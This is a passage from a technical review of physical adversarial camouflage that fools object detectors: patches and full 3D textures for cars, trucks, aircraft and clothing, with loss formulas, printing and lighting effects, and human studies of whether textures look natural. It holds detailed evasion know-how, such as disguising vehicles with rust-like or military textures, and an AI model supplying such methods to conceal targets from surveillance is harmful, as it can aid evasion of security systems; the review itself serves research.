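AdvCam could also fool a classifier through changes to the background. Altered posters on a wall made a classifier label the minivan in front of them a traffic light, and an altered price tag made a revolver register as "toilet tissue". A classifier uses the whole image, including the background, but a detector scores separate boxes, so an attack from outside an object's box works only if the surroundings affect that box's score.

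*Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) compares patches on and beside aircraft. The researchers attacked YOLOv2 in aerial and satellite photographs and optimised a separate patch for each layout. As a control, they used random noise of the same size in the same place. The table gives average precision (AP) in percent. AP without a patch is 100 by definition, because they treated the detector's own results on the clean images as correct.

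| Layout | Share of the aircraft's box | AP with noise | AP with optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.6 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Two smaller ones, on the aircraft | 1.1% | 95.4 | 48.9 |
| Small and less colourful, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.3 | 77.4 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large patch on the aircraft was the most effective, but half of its effect came from just covering the aircraft. Optimisation added more to the effect of the small patch (56 points) than to that of the large one (47 points). A noise patch beside the aircraft had almost no effect, and an optimised one lowered AP by only 16 points. Making the small patch less colourful removed 70% of what optimisation had added, so an ordinary-looking texture would probably have worked less well than the brightly coloured patches.

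Adhikari and colleagues worked only with image files. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches for cars and photographed them from a tenth-floor balcony and a drone. One design went on the car's roof. The other was three strips laid on the ground, so a driver could park between them without altering the car. In their published examples, roof patches lowered the detector's scores for two cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396, and the strips lowered its score for another from 0.914 to 0.288.

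These examples suggest that strips on the ground can be as effective as a patch on the roof, although the strips had almost twice the area. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared the layouts more fully in image files, using YOLOv3 and a random patch as the control. Without a patch, AP was 56.2%. Each cell gives the value for the random patch, followed by the value for the optimised one.

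| Layout | AP (%) | Average reduction in objectness score |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0 → 6.0 | 29.1% → 72.6% |
| Strips on three sides | 27.3 → 7.5 | 20.7% → 85.5% |
| Strips on two sides | 39.7 → 10.9 | 15.7% → 67.4% |

Woo and Lee call the three strips the strongest layout in image files because they reduced the score most, but the roof patch lowered AP slightly more. They also attribute the fall in AP mainly to the optimised pattern. This does not hold for the roof, where the random control patch alone lowered AP by 36 points, out of a total drop of 50.

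When printed, the roof patch worked better than the strips. With the car in direct sun on the street, it reduced the average score to 25% and 29% of the original value in two series, while the strips left it at 43% and 75%. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being visible more consistently. The patch was less effective in two sunlit series from the car park, where the score stayed at 51% and 75%. Woo and Lee credit the printed results to an earlier paper, and the scenes and camera heights match those of Du and colleagues, so the figures are probably not an independent confirmation.

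A patch far from the object is the least effective. In the paper that introduced the scale-adaptive attack, a patch placed on aircraft lowered AP by 48.2 points on the aerial photographs of the DOTA collection, while DPatch, which sits in the upper left corner of the image, lowered it by 1.7 points.

Splitting a patch into pieces helps only if the pieces are well placed. In the study of small patches on aircraft, several randomly placed copies of one patch had an ASR of 67.6%, while a single patch with the same total area had 82.3%. In a further test with 5% coverage, the same researchers optimised the pieces and placed them with the combined map. The ASR rose from 74.5% with one piece to 83.3% with two, then stayed between 82.5% and 86.5% with three to five. A few separate stains may also look more natural than one large one, so this layout is worth considering for rust.

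### Why vehicles led to full 3D textures

A camera at street level can't see a patch on a roof, and a patch on the left door can go out of view when the vehicle turns. An attacker who does not know where the camera will be therefore has to cover every side. Full coverage suits military patterns, since armies paint whole vehicles, but a lorry rusted all over would look abandoned.

The optimisation then needs a 3D model, whose surface consists of small flat faces. Software unwraps the surface by giving every face a place in a flat image, the texture. To render a view, it finds the face visible at each pixel and looks up the colour in the texture. A differentiable renderer also records how each pixel depends on the texture, so the detector's gradient can travel back to the surface. For a texture point $T_q$ and a pixel $I_{v,p}$ in view $v$, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

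$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_q} = \sum_{v}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_{v,p}}\,\frac{\partial I_{v,p}}{\partial T_q}$$

Suppose brightening a point on the left door changes the loss by −0.3 per unit in a view from the front left and by +0.1 in a view from the rear left. In a view from the right, the door is hidden, so the point has no effect. The changes sum to −0.2, so the optimiser brightens the point, which helps the attack in the first view and slightly harms it in the second.

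*TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) applies this approach to a model of the M923, a military truck. It changes only the body and the tarpaulin, leaving out the wheels, bumper, exhaust and other parts that people do not usually paint. The pictures come from the game engine Unreal Engine 5, which does not supply the gradients that the optimisation needs, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the engine. A simple differentiable renderer draws the textured truck, and the network makes the result look realistic using a depth map and a picture of the same truck in plain grey.

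The adversarial loss for YOLOv8 has two parts. Write $b_{i,c}$ for the confidence of box $i$ in class $c$, and $\text{IoP}_i$ for the share of the box that lies within the truck's true box:

$$L_{adv} = -\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i:\,\text{IoP}_i>0.6}\log(1-b_{i,c}) \;+\; 0.01\sum_{i:\,\text{IoU}_i>0.45}\text{IoU}_i$$

A small box around the cab has an IoP of 1, although it covers little of the truck. The first sum therefore penalises it. This sum runs over all 80 classes, so the attack gains nothing by making the detector label the truck a bus. A confidence of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while a confidence of 0.1 adds 0.11. Unlike AdvCam's loss, this one levels off once the detector no longer finds the truck.

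The researchers placed the truck in 25 positions in a virtual landscape and viewed it from 5 to 35 metres away. They set aside eight positions for testing.

| Texture | AP | Images in which YOLOv8 found the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Original single colour | 0.73 | 74.5% |
| Ordinary military camouflage | 0.81 | 82.4% |
| Random pixels | 0.67 | 68.1% |
| TACO | 0.01 | 1.0% |

Random pixels over the truck's whole body lowered AP by only 0.06, and ordinary camouflage made the truck easier to detect, so nearly all of TACO's effect comes from the optimisation. In tests by Adhikari and colleagues, however, noise on 4% of an aircraft's bounding box almost halved AP. The two sets of tests used different detectors and targets, but one likely reason for the gap is that a repainted truck keeps its outline, wheels and windows, while an opaque square can hide parts of an aircraft.

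The 1% figure needs some caution. The paper assigns 17,000 images to the optimisation and 8,000 to the test, but later describes optimising the texture on "8000 unseen samples". If these were the test images, the result overstates how well the texture works in new places. All images were rendered, and the texture was not tested on a real truck. The texture also does not imitate rust or a military pattern, because the only loss term for its appearance encourages smoothness. A texture that did imitate them would probably be less effective.

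Dimitriu and colleagues did not test their texture on only part of a vehicle. They cite an earlier method, the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, as evidence that covering the whole body works better than attaching patches. The Voronoi patterns suggest the same is true for people, since they worked as clothing but barely at all as pasted squares. Neither result shows how much of a vehicle a rust-like texture would have to cover to work from every side.

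### Where the fit fails

Curved panels distort a flat pattern. DTA, an early vehicle attack, projected a repeated pattern onto the car from the camera's direction, and Dimitriu and colleagues report that this caused errors on surfaces that were not flat. On a panel tilted 60 degrees away from the direction of projection, the pattern stretches to twice its length. Its successor, ACTIVE, projects from three perpendicular directions and uses the best-facing ones, which limits the stretch to a factor of about 1.7. Complex models still caused mismatches between the pattern and the surface, so later methods assign texture to each face directly.

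Unwrapping a vehicle's surface into a flat image also creates seams. Hu and colleagues solved this problem for clothing by using a second layout. TACO's smoothness loss compares each point with its neighbours in the flat image, so it doesn't match colours across a seam.

Repeating one small tile avoids some of this work, but it gives the attacker less freedom, and a pattern optimised at one size may not work at another. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank their large patch to the size of the small one, it lowered AP by 24 points more than noise did, compared with 56 points more for the patch optimised at the small size.

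Texture has little effect on surfaces that the camera sees poorly. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025), which attacks a classifier that estimates how full a trailer is, excludes such surfaces before the optimisation begins. The software sends rays from the camera into the trailer and keeps only points on surfaces that are large enough and not seen at a grazing angle. A wall viewed at 10 degrees to its surface, for instance, appears only 17% as wide as it does from straight ahead. The method works for a fixed camera, but a camera on a moving drone would see a different set of surfaces at every moment.

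The target's size in the image also varies. In aerial pictures, a patch of fixed size may cover a small aircraft completely and have no effect on a large one. The scale-adaptive attack, called Patch-Noobj, therefore resizes the patch for each aircraft. For an aircraft $w$ pixels wide and a patch that starts out $p$ pixels wide, the scaling ratio is

$$s = \frac{\alpha\, w/4}{p}$$

where $\alpha$ is an adjustable factor. With $\alpha = 1$ and a patch that starts at 30 pixels, an aircraft 200 pixels wide receives a patch of 50 pixels, and one 40 pixels wide receives a patch of 10. Either way, the patch covers a sixteenth of the aircraft's box.

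Patch-Noobj lowered YOLOv3's AP for aircraft from 93.1% to 44.9% on DOTA and from 92.0% to 71.8% on RSOD, another aerial collection. The comparison did not include a random patch as a control. Noise on 4% of the box had lowered YOLOv2's AP by 47 points on the same DOTA pictures, so covering part of the box may explain much of Patch-Noobj's effect too.

Starting with a larger patch helped only up to 30 by 30 pixels, and patches of 40 and 50 pixels did slightly worse. The formula resizes every patch to cover the same share of the aircraft, so the starting size affects only how much detail the patch can hold. More detail evidently stopped helping, though Dimitriu and colleagues treat the result as a limit on useful size. They cite a similar observation from an early study of vehicle camouflage.

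An attacker can resize the patch for each aircraft before printing it, but its size in the picture still changes with the height of the camera. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* therefore rescales the patch during optimisation according to the height at which a drone took each photograph, from 25 to 120 metres. With the same lens, a patch 48 pixels wide at 25 metres shrinks to 10 pixels at 120 metres.

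## Printing, colour, light and distance

A texture in an image file reaches the detector as exact pixel values. On a real surface, its appearance also depends on the ink or dye, the shape of the surface, the lighting and how small it looks in the camera's picture. Researchers call the resulting loss of effectiveness the digital-to-physical gap.

Adapting the *Rust-Style Patch* to physical conditions raised its success rate in print from 22.0% to 70.6%. The rate in image files was 95.7%, so adaptation recovered about two-thirds of the loss from printing. The adapted patch also changed the picture slightly more, lowering its structural similarity to the clean image from 0.889 to 0.858. Deng and colleagues tested the adaptation only as a whole, so their result does not show how much of the gain came from adapting to colour, light or viewing angle.

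### Colours that a printer can reproduce

Screens can show some bright, saturated colours that no mixture of inks can match. The usual countermeasure is a printable-colour loss, often called the non-printability score (NPS). Du and colleagues used it for their car patches in the form

$$NPS(P) = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_{u,v} - c \rVert_2$$

where $p_{u,v}$ is the colour of the texture $P$ at position $(u,v)$ and $C$ is a set of printable colours. For example, a pixel might have red, green and blue values of (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) when the nearest printable green is (0.2, 0.5, 0.2). The pixel then adds $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01} = 0.42$ to the sum, and the optimiser can reduce this by making the green duller.

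Du and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.01. If the software averages the distances over all pixels, as such a small weight suggests, replacing a whole patch of the bright green with the printable one would lower the loss by only 0.004. The detector's score can change the loss by up to 1, so the term would have little effect on any colour that helps the attack. Woo and Lee used the same weight in 2026 and did not vary it, so neither study shows how much the term helps.

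The set $C$ also describes only one printer and material under one light. The loss doesn't make a texture look ordinary, because bright magenta is easy to print. A fixed palette makes the loss unnecessary if the printer can reproduce every colour in it.

Some printing errors also give the optimiser no gradient to follow. If 1.0 is the highest possible colour value, values of 1.1 and 1.2 both print as 1.0, so a small change makes no difference to the result. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) handles such errors with a straight-through estimator. The software applies the distortion $D$ when it computes the picture but ignores it when it computes the gradient of the loss $L$:

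$$y = D(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

The optimiser therefore accounts for the distorted colours and still has a direction for changing them. The approximation is poor when the printer shifts colours so strongly that a change in the file produces a very different change on paper.

The paper reports that patches made with this method lowered AP50 to 4.22% while changing each pixel only slightly. This would be an exception to the rule that a physical attack has to be visible. However, the tests used photographs of printouts and the driving simulator CARLA, so they do not show that such faint patterns remain effective outdoors.

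### Fading, dirt and dye

Colour tests in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* show that even printable colours have to be reproduced accurately. The Fraunhofer researchers replaced the palette of each optimised clothing pattern with another and left every cell in place. AP returned to roughly the level of the unoptimised reference patterns. The layout therefore works only with the colours used during the optimisation.

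Changing a single colour weakened the attack less. The researchers varied the hue, saturation and brightness of each colour in turn in one Forest Spring pattern, which changed AP by up to about 0.17. Lightening a very dark green almost to lime had this effect, whereas making the same green more saturated barely mattered. Shifting a mid-green towards cyan strengthened the attack, but the effect faded as the colour moved further towards purple. The optimisation had lowered AP by about 0.32 with this palette, so a rise of 0.17 would cancel roughly half of that reduction.

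A dye that gets one colour slightly wrong would therefore probably weaken the attack only slightly. Fading and dirt are harder to judge because they change all the colours at once, though less drastically than a new palette does. The Fraunhofer researchers did not test a moderate shift of the whole palette, which would be the most relevant test for a worn uniform.

Dust also affects dark colours more than light ones. The dark green in the test has a green value of 20 out of 255, and the mid-green has 104. If a film of pale dust with a green value of 180 supplies a fifth of the colour the camera sees, these values rise to 52 and 119. The dark green becomes more than twice as bright, while the mid-green brightens by 14%. Their difference shrinks from 84 to 67, which weakens the contrast along the borders that the optimiser positioned.

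### Folds and gloss

Cloth bends the pattern as soon as somebody wears it. To prepare for this, many researchers warp the texture randomly during the optimisation. The Voronoi study credits Xu and colleagues, who made an adversarial T-shirt, with using a thin-plate spline. This is a smooth warp that moves each point $p$ of the texture to

$$p' = Ap + b + \sum_k w_k\, r_k^2 \ln r_k, \qquad r_k = \lVert p - a_k \rVert$$

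The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ stretch, turn and shift the whole texture. The points $a_k$ are anchors, and the weights $w_k$ determine how the texture bends around them. The software moves the anchors at random and calculates the weights that make the rest of the texture move smoothly with them.

A gentle warp of this kind can stretch a pattern, but it cannot tuck a strip of cloth into a fold so that the two sides of the strip meet, which a 3D model of the garment can represent. Hu and colleagues' printed camouflage lost most of its effect without the two warps they used to simulate cloth better.

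Gloss on painted metal and plastic stickers causes a different loss of colour, because highlights add white light to the colours beneath them. If a brown area has a brightness of 0.2 and a green one 0.4, a highlight of 0.7 raises them to 0.9 and 1.1, but the camera cannot record more than 1.0, so the recorded difference falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Random brightness changes during training do not prepare a texture for this, because they usually alter the whole texture equally, whereas a highlight covers one part and moves with the camera.

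### Fine detail at a distance

Detail that prints well can still be lost at a distance. Du and colleagues' roof patch was 200 by 160 pixels in the file and about 1.19 by 0.84 metres in print. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, the resolution in Shrestha and colleagues' decal tests, it would be about 21 by 15 pixels in the photograph. Each of those pixels would blend about a hundred pixels of the original pattern.

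Total-variation loss, $TV(P)$, penalises narrow stripes more than wide ones. This encourages patterns that remain distinct at a distance, because narrow stripes are the first to merge into uniform grey as the camera moves away. The loss has the same formula as AdvCam's smoothness loss, and for colour textures the software repeats the sum for red, green and blue.

In their June 2026 study, Woo and Lee measured how much smoothing helps. They trained YOLOv3 on everyday photographs and then on overhead pictures of cars. For each patch $P$, they minimised

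$$L(P) = \max(S) + 0.01\,NPS(P) + \gamma\,TV(P)$$

where $\max(S)$ is the highest objectness score that the detector gives anywhere in the picture. During the optimisation, they also randomly changed the size, rotation, brightness and contrast of the patch. They varied the weight $\gamma$ for the layout with three strips on the ground around the car. The table shows the average reduction in the objectness score, both in the street photographs and in copies with simulated weather.

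| Smoothing weight $\gamma$ | Original photographs | With simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 80.8% | 71.3% |
| 2.5 | 79.4% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| 5.5 | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 53.5% | 56.3% |
| 40 | 47.2% | 53.2% |

Woo and Lee attribute the benefit of moderate smoothing partly to the need for a pattern stable enough for physical use. But these tests used image files, so better printing cannot explain the gain. The strips were probably too detailed for the pictures. Each strip was 400 pixels long in the file and 3.2 metres long on the ground, or 8 millimetres per pixel, which is far finer than an aerial picture can show once reduced to 256 pixels across. Each time the software shrinks the strip to a slightly different size, it may use different pixels. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the result depends less on which ones the software uses.

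Too much smoothing removes the pattern. At a smoothing weight of 40, the strips were almost uniform in colour, yet they still reduced the score by 47.2%, compared with 20.7% for strips of random pixels. Much of the effect may therefore come from having a suitable colour next to the car. Woo and Lee chose 2.5 as the standard weight because it combined a strong attack with a less unnatural appearance.

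Smoothing does not account for the camera's distance. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* does so by resizing the patch according to the drone's height. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that changes of scale have received little attention compared with printability, smoothness and viewing angle.

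Blur and compression remove detail after the light has reached the camera. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 20 centimetres during an exposure of 1/50 of a second, or between three and four pixels at the resolution above. Common image and video formats then discard some fine detail, especially in colour. Random noise, which Du and colleagues added during the optimisation, makes a pattern less sensitive to small errors in single pixels, but it does not imitate motion blur, which smears the whole pattern in one direction.

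### Weather in the simulation

Woo and Lee also tested whether a patch becomes stronger if the optimisation includes simulated weather. For each picture, the software chose one of seven options with equal probability: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. It applied the effect after pasting in the patch, so the weather altered both the patch and the scene.

The table compares patches optimised without weather (before the arrow) and with weather (after the arrow). A stronger attack reduces objectness more and results in a lower AP.

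| Layout and test pictures | Reduction in objectness | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, original | 72.6% → 53.8% | 6.0% → 4.1% |
| Roof, simulated weather | 64.1% → 54.4% | 7.1% → 6.4% |
| Three strips, original | 85.5% → 79.4% | 7.5% → 4.9% |
| Three strips, simulated weather | 78.0% → 71.8% | 9.5% → 6.6% |
| Two strips, original | 67.4% → 66.5% | 10.9% → 5.5% |
| Two strips, simulated weather | 62.4% → 59.4% | 13.5% → 12.3% |

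Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather does not improve the patches and may weaken them. In all six comparisons, their objectness figures support this conclusion but their AP figures contradict it, a discrepancy the paper does not discuss.

The two measures can disagree because a large average reduction may leave some cars easy to detect. If two cars each score 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5, a patch that lowers their scores to 0.05 and 0.6 achieves an average reduction of 64% but hides only one car. Another patch that lowers both scores to 0.4 hides both cars, although its average reduction is only 56%. False boxes can also lower AP without affecting the reduction in objectness. The study therefore doesn't establish whether simulated weather helps an attacker who wants to go undetected.

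If the simulation does weaken the patches, it may have been too severe. Only one picture in seven stayed unchanged, and darkening could turn a scene almost black. Even without a patch, the simulated weather lowered the detector's AP from 56.2% to 34.2%, so the detector already performed poorly on many of these pictures. Woo and Lee suggest that fog and blur partly hid the patch and that different kinds of weather shifted its colours in different directions.

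Du and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021, also by measuring objectness. In their street scene, the roof patch reduced objectness by an average of 71.2% without simulated weather and 60.2% with it. The patches optimised with weather also looked dimmer, which suggests the optimiser was adapting to darker scenes.

### Printed patches on full-size cars

The results for printed patches in Woo and Lee's paper come from Du and colleagues, who filmed three full-size cars from a balcony 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. The table gives the average objectness score with the roof patch as a share of the score without it.

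| Car | Street, sun | Street, shade | Street, moving | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 25.1% | 25.5% | 34.3% | 50.9% (sun) |
| White | 28.5% | 19.7% | 28.6% | 74.6% (sun) |
| Blue | – | – | – | 20.8% (shade) |

In the street, printing hardly weakened the roof patch. The digital patch had reduced the score to 28.8% of its original value on average, which is within the range of the printed results. Shade did not weaken the patch either, perhaps because cameras adjust their exposure to the scene.

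The gap between digital and printed results was much larger in the car park. In image files, the roof patch left 12.2% of the score there, and a random pattern left 48.7%. The printed patches on the two sunlit cars left 50.9% and 74.6%, no better than the random pattern in the digital test. The greater height may be one reason, but the scenes also differed in their cameras and patches. The blue car's better result does not isolate the effect of shade, because its score was already lower without a patch.

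Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern as a control, so the street results show that the printed patches worked, but not how much of the effect came from covering the roof with paper.

### Separating paint from light

Random brightness changes only crudely approximate real light. Du and colleagues raised or lowered pixel values by up to 0.1 and varied the contrast by up to 20%. A shadow that removes four-fifths of the light lowers a pixel value of 0.6 to 0.12, a much larger change, and its edge may run across the texture. Woo and Lee acknowledge that their simulated weather leaves out moving shadows and shadows that cover part of a patch.

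One remedy is to match the pasted texture to the light in each picture. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) does this for aerial images during optimisation. Its tests on 3D scenes from a graphics engine support the approach, but they do not include real printing errors.

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates how light reflects from the vehicle. It starts with photographs taken from many directions and uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs. The software adjusts the position, shape, opacity and colour of the blobs until their rendered image matches the photographs. The result can look more realistic than a model from a driving simulator, and the software can still calculate how each blob affects the detector.

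In ordinary Gaussian splatting, each blob's colour varies with the viewing direction. This captures highlights well, but it also allows the optimiser to produce one pattern for a camera on the left and another for a camera on the right, which no printed surface can do. Lou and colleagues encountered this problem in PGA, an earlier version of their method.

R-PGA therefore stores the surface colour, or albedo, separately from the light. Each blob also has values for roughness and metallic reflection, and a direction in which its surface faces. The light $L_o$ that leaves a point towards the camera is

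$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i)\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega_i$, $n$ is the direction the surface faces, and $\omega_o$ is the direction of the camera. The function $f_r$ describes how the material reflects light, and the integral adds up the light from all directions above the surface. For matt paint, the result is proportional to the albedo times the total incoming light. A brightness of 0.3 could come from paint with an albedo of 0.3 in full light or 0.6 in half light. Storing albedo and lighting separately lets the optimiser change the paint and test it under many kinds of light.

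The method renders only the vehicle this way. A separate image model repaints the background to match the new light, because the researchers found that reconstructing the whole scene produced serious errors at its edges.

R-PGA also concentrates on conditions under which the attack tends to fail. It divides the possible combinations of viewing angle, distance and light into groups and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. After testing group $i$ with the current texture and obtaining the loss $L_i$, it updates the score and then chooses the next group with probability $P_i$:

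$$s_i \leftarrow \mu s_i + (1-\mu)L_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Lou and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.5 and $\tau$ to 1. With two groups scoring 0.9 and 0.1, the software would choose the harder one 69% of the time. This is a compromise between averaging over all conditions, as in expectation over transformation, and optimising only for the worst one.

In simulation, R-PGA lowered YOLOv3's AP50 from 0.525 to 0.023. Without the separate surface colour, AP50 fell only to 0.082, and without the focus on hard conditions, only to 0.065. Both parts helped, but these tests did not involve printing.

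For the physical test, the researchers put printed stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They photographed it from all sides at two camera angles, from 20 to 50 centimetres away and under three levels of light, which gave about 1,200 images per method. The table lists YOLOv3's AP50 for R-PGA and five earlier methods for vehicle textures.

| Texture | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
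|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.833 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 | 0.627 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

R-PGA was the strongest method under every light, though its lead is smaller than the paper claims. Lou and colleagues report a lead of 0.061 over RAUCA-E2E, but ACTIVE, the better of the two rivals, was 0.044 behind. R-PGA lowered AP50 by 96% in simulation but by 69% in print. It was also weaker in low light, where AP50 was almost twice as high as in normal light.

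Testing camouflage under only one light can be misleading. GCAC beat ACTIVE in simulation and was slightly stronger in normal light, but in low light the detector found the car with GCAC almost as well as without any camouflage.

The test did not include a random sticker pattern. R-PGA also has no loss term to make its textures look natural. An attacker who wants the car to look rusty or military would have fewer textures to choose from, so a disguised texture would probably perform worse than these results.

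### Model cars and full-size cars

Scale models let researchers test every side of a vehicle cheaply and compare methods from the same angles and in the same light. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier attacks on cars had used simulators or, at most, toy cars. Their own full-size test could not cover every combination of light and movement, partly because of the cost and the need for approval from the aviation authorities.

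A 1:24 model car photographed from 20 to 50 centimetres away looks as large as a real car seen from 4.8 to 12 metres. This imitates the view from a nearby roadside camera fairly well, but not the view from a drone at 60 metres. The researchers could have matched the car's apparent size from the drone by photographing the model from 2.5 metres, but 2.5 metres of indoor air cannot reproduce the haze over a real car park.

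Sunlight is equally strong at both ends of a car, but a lamp one metre from the middle of a 20-centimetre model lights the near end about 50% more strongly than the far end. A camera that close may also have only part of the model in focus.

A full-size car has 576 times the surface area of the model, so a texture that fits on a few small stickers would need many large sheets or a paint job. The sheets could be slightly misaligned and vary in colour. Fine detail is easier to print at full size, however, because a one-millimetre dot on the model corresponds to 2.4 centimetres on the car. A model on a table also collects no road dirt and does not fade in the sun. Fang and colleagues' projected camouflage tests even fewer of these effects, because it uses neither ink nor paint.

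Full-size tests include these problems but usually cover few objects, such as the three cars in Du and colleagues' videos or the one person in VFACamou's drone trial. Researchers could measure how much scale-model tests miss by photographing the same texture on a 1:24 model and on the real car from 24 times as far away.

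## Whether people notice the texture

A texture that works when printed and seen in daylight can still fail because a person notices it. Researchers often call their textures "natural" or "stealthy", but these words can mean several things. A texture looks natural if people take it for something real, such as rust or an ordinary printed jacket. It is unsuspicious if it gives them no reason to look closer or raise an alarm. It conceals an object only if people take longer to find the object or miss it more often.

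A rusty van in a yard looks natural and arouses no suspicion, but a guard sees it at once. Orange-brown stains on white paint may even make the van easier to spot. A soldier in good woodland camouflage is hard to find among trees, but alarming once seen. A car painted like grass might disappear in an aerial photograph of a meadow but look absurd from the road.

Naturalness is the easiest of these qualities to test, because researchers can show people a picture and ask how natural it looks. To measure suspicion, they would have to give people another task, such as counting cars in traffic footage, and record how many mention the altered object unprompted. To measure concealment, they have to time how long people search for the object and count how often they fail to find it. Researchers studying adversarial textures have mostly asked people about appearance.

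### How natural AdvCam's images looked

Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam with 130 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The participants made 1,953 judgements, about 15 each. They saw one image at a time, in random order, and chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".

Participants called AdvCam's images natural 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for images in which an attack had changed each pixel by at most 16 levels and 19.0% for ordinary adversarial patches. AdvCam's lead over the small pixel changes could be due to chance, because each percentage has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points and judgements by the same person are not independent. Its lead of more than 60 points over the patches is far too large to be chance.

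The participants did not rate unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how good 80.7% is. If people also call about 81% of ordinary photographs natural, AdvCam made the images look no less natural. If they call 95% of ordinary photographs natural, AdvCam made about one image in seven look unnatural.

The researchers also removed failed attacks before the study. AdvCam had failed on 28 of the 150 photographs even at the highest weight on the adversarial loss, and those images would probably have looked the most altered. Removing them makes sense if the study is only about how successful attacks look. But the other two methods failed on different numbers of photographs, so the participants did not judge the three methods on the same set.

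All the images were digital, so the participants saw no paper edges, glare or printing errors. They also saw no rust, because each object had received the style of another object of the same kind. A rust stain has to look believable on a clean surface, which is probably harder.

### Matching a vehicle to its surroundings

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* includes two human studies. In the first, Fang and colleagues used 15 street-level photographs from COCO and 15 aerial ones from LINZ. Each question showed the original photograph, a copy with a box around the vehicle, and the area whose style the vehicle should imitate. Participants chose the best match from three edited versions, one made by the new method and the other two by Diff-PGD and AdvCam.

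Participants answered 15 questions about vehicles that imitated their immediate surroundings (the image-level strategy) and 15 about vehicles that imitated something common in the scene, such as grass or water (the scene-level strategy). The table shows how often they chose each method.

| Strategy | New method | Diff-PGD | AdvCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | 53.1% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Scene-level | 85.3% | 11.7% | 3.0% |

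The new method clearly did best with the scene-level strategy. With the image-level strategy, its lead came from the street-level photographs, and it did about as well as Diff-PGD on the aerial ones. The paper does not give the number of participants, so the precision of the percentages is unknown. AdvCam and Diff-PGD were also at a disadvantage because they accept only a square piece of the reference area as their style image.

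Fang and colleagues treat these preferences as a measure of stealth, but the study measured only similarity to a chosen area. A car covered in leafy green can match a tree closely and still look strange in a car park. The box also showed participants where the vehicle was, so the study did not test how easily people would find it. Participants had to pick one of three versions, so even the preferred one may have looked poor.

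Fang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their method with others is difficult, because people may also react to damage to the vehicle's structure. In the second study, they therefore compared the complete image-level method with versions that each lacked one part, such as the style loss. Participants saw the real photograph and three edited vehicles, and were asked which one "best matches the environment / appears most natural in the entire scene".

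Participants chose the complete method in 94.6% of cases on COCO and 71.4% on LINZ, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the omitted parts improve the vehicle's appearance. But the question combines matching the environment with looking natural, and the two can conflict. A bright red car in a meadow looks natural because people often see red cars, but it doesn't match the grass. Participants also couldn't choose the unaltered vehicle, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred it.

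### Why structural similarity is a poor substitute

Many researchers use a formula instead of asking people. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. For a window $x$ in the clean image and the same window $y$ in the altered one, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

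Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two windows, which is high if both are light and dark in the same places. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their usual values are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical windows score 1. The image's score is the average over all windows.

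SSIM measures how much a picture has changed, not how natural it looks. On a smooth white panel with a brightness of 0.8, a flat brown sticker with a brightness of 0.3 gets a similarity score of 0.66. Realistic mottled rust with the same average brightness as the sticker and a variance of 0.01 scores only 0.05, because the clean panel has no texture to match. The usual version of SSIM also ignores colour, so a violet stain would score the same as a brown one with the same light and dark areas.

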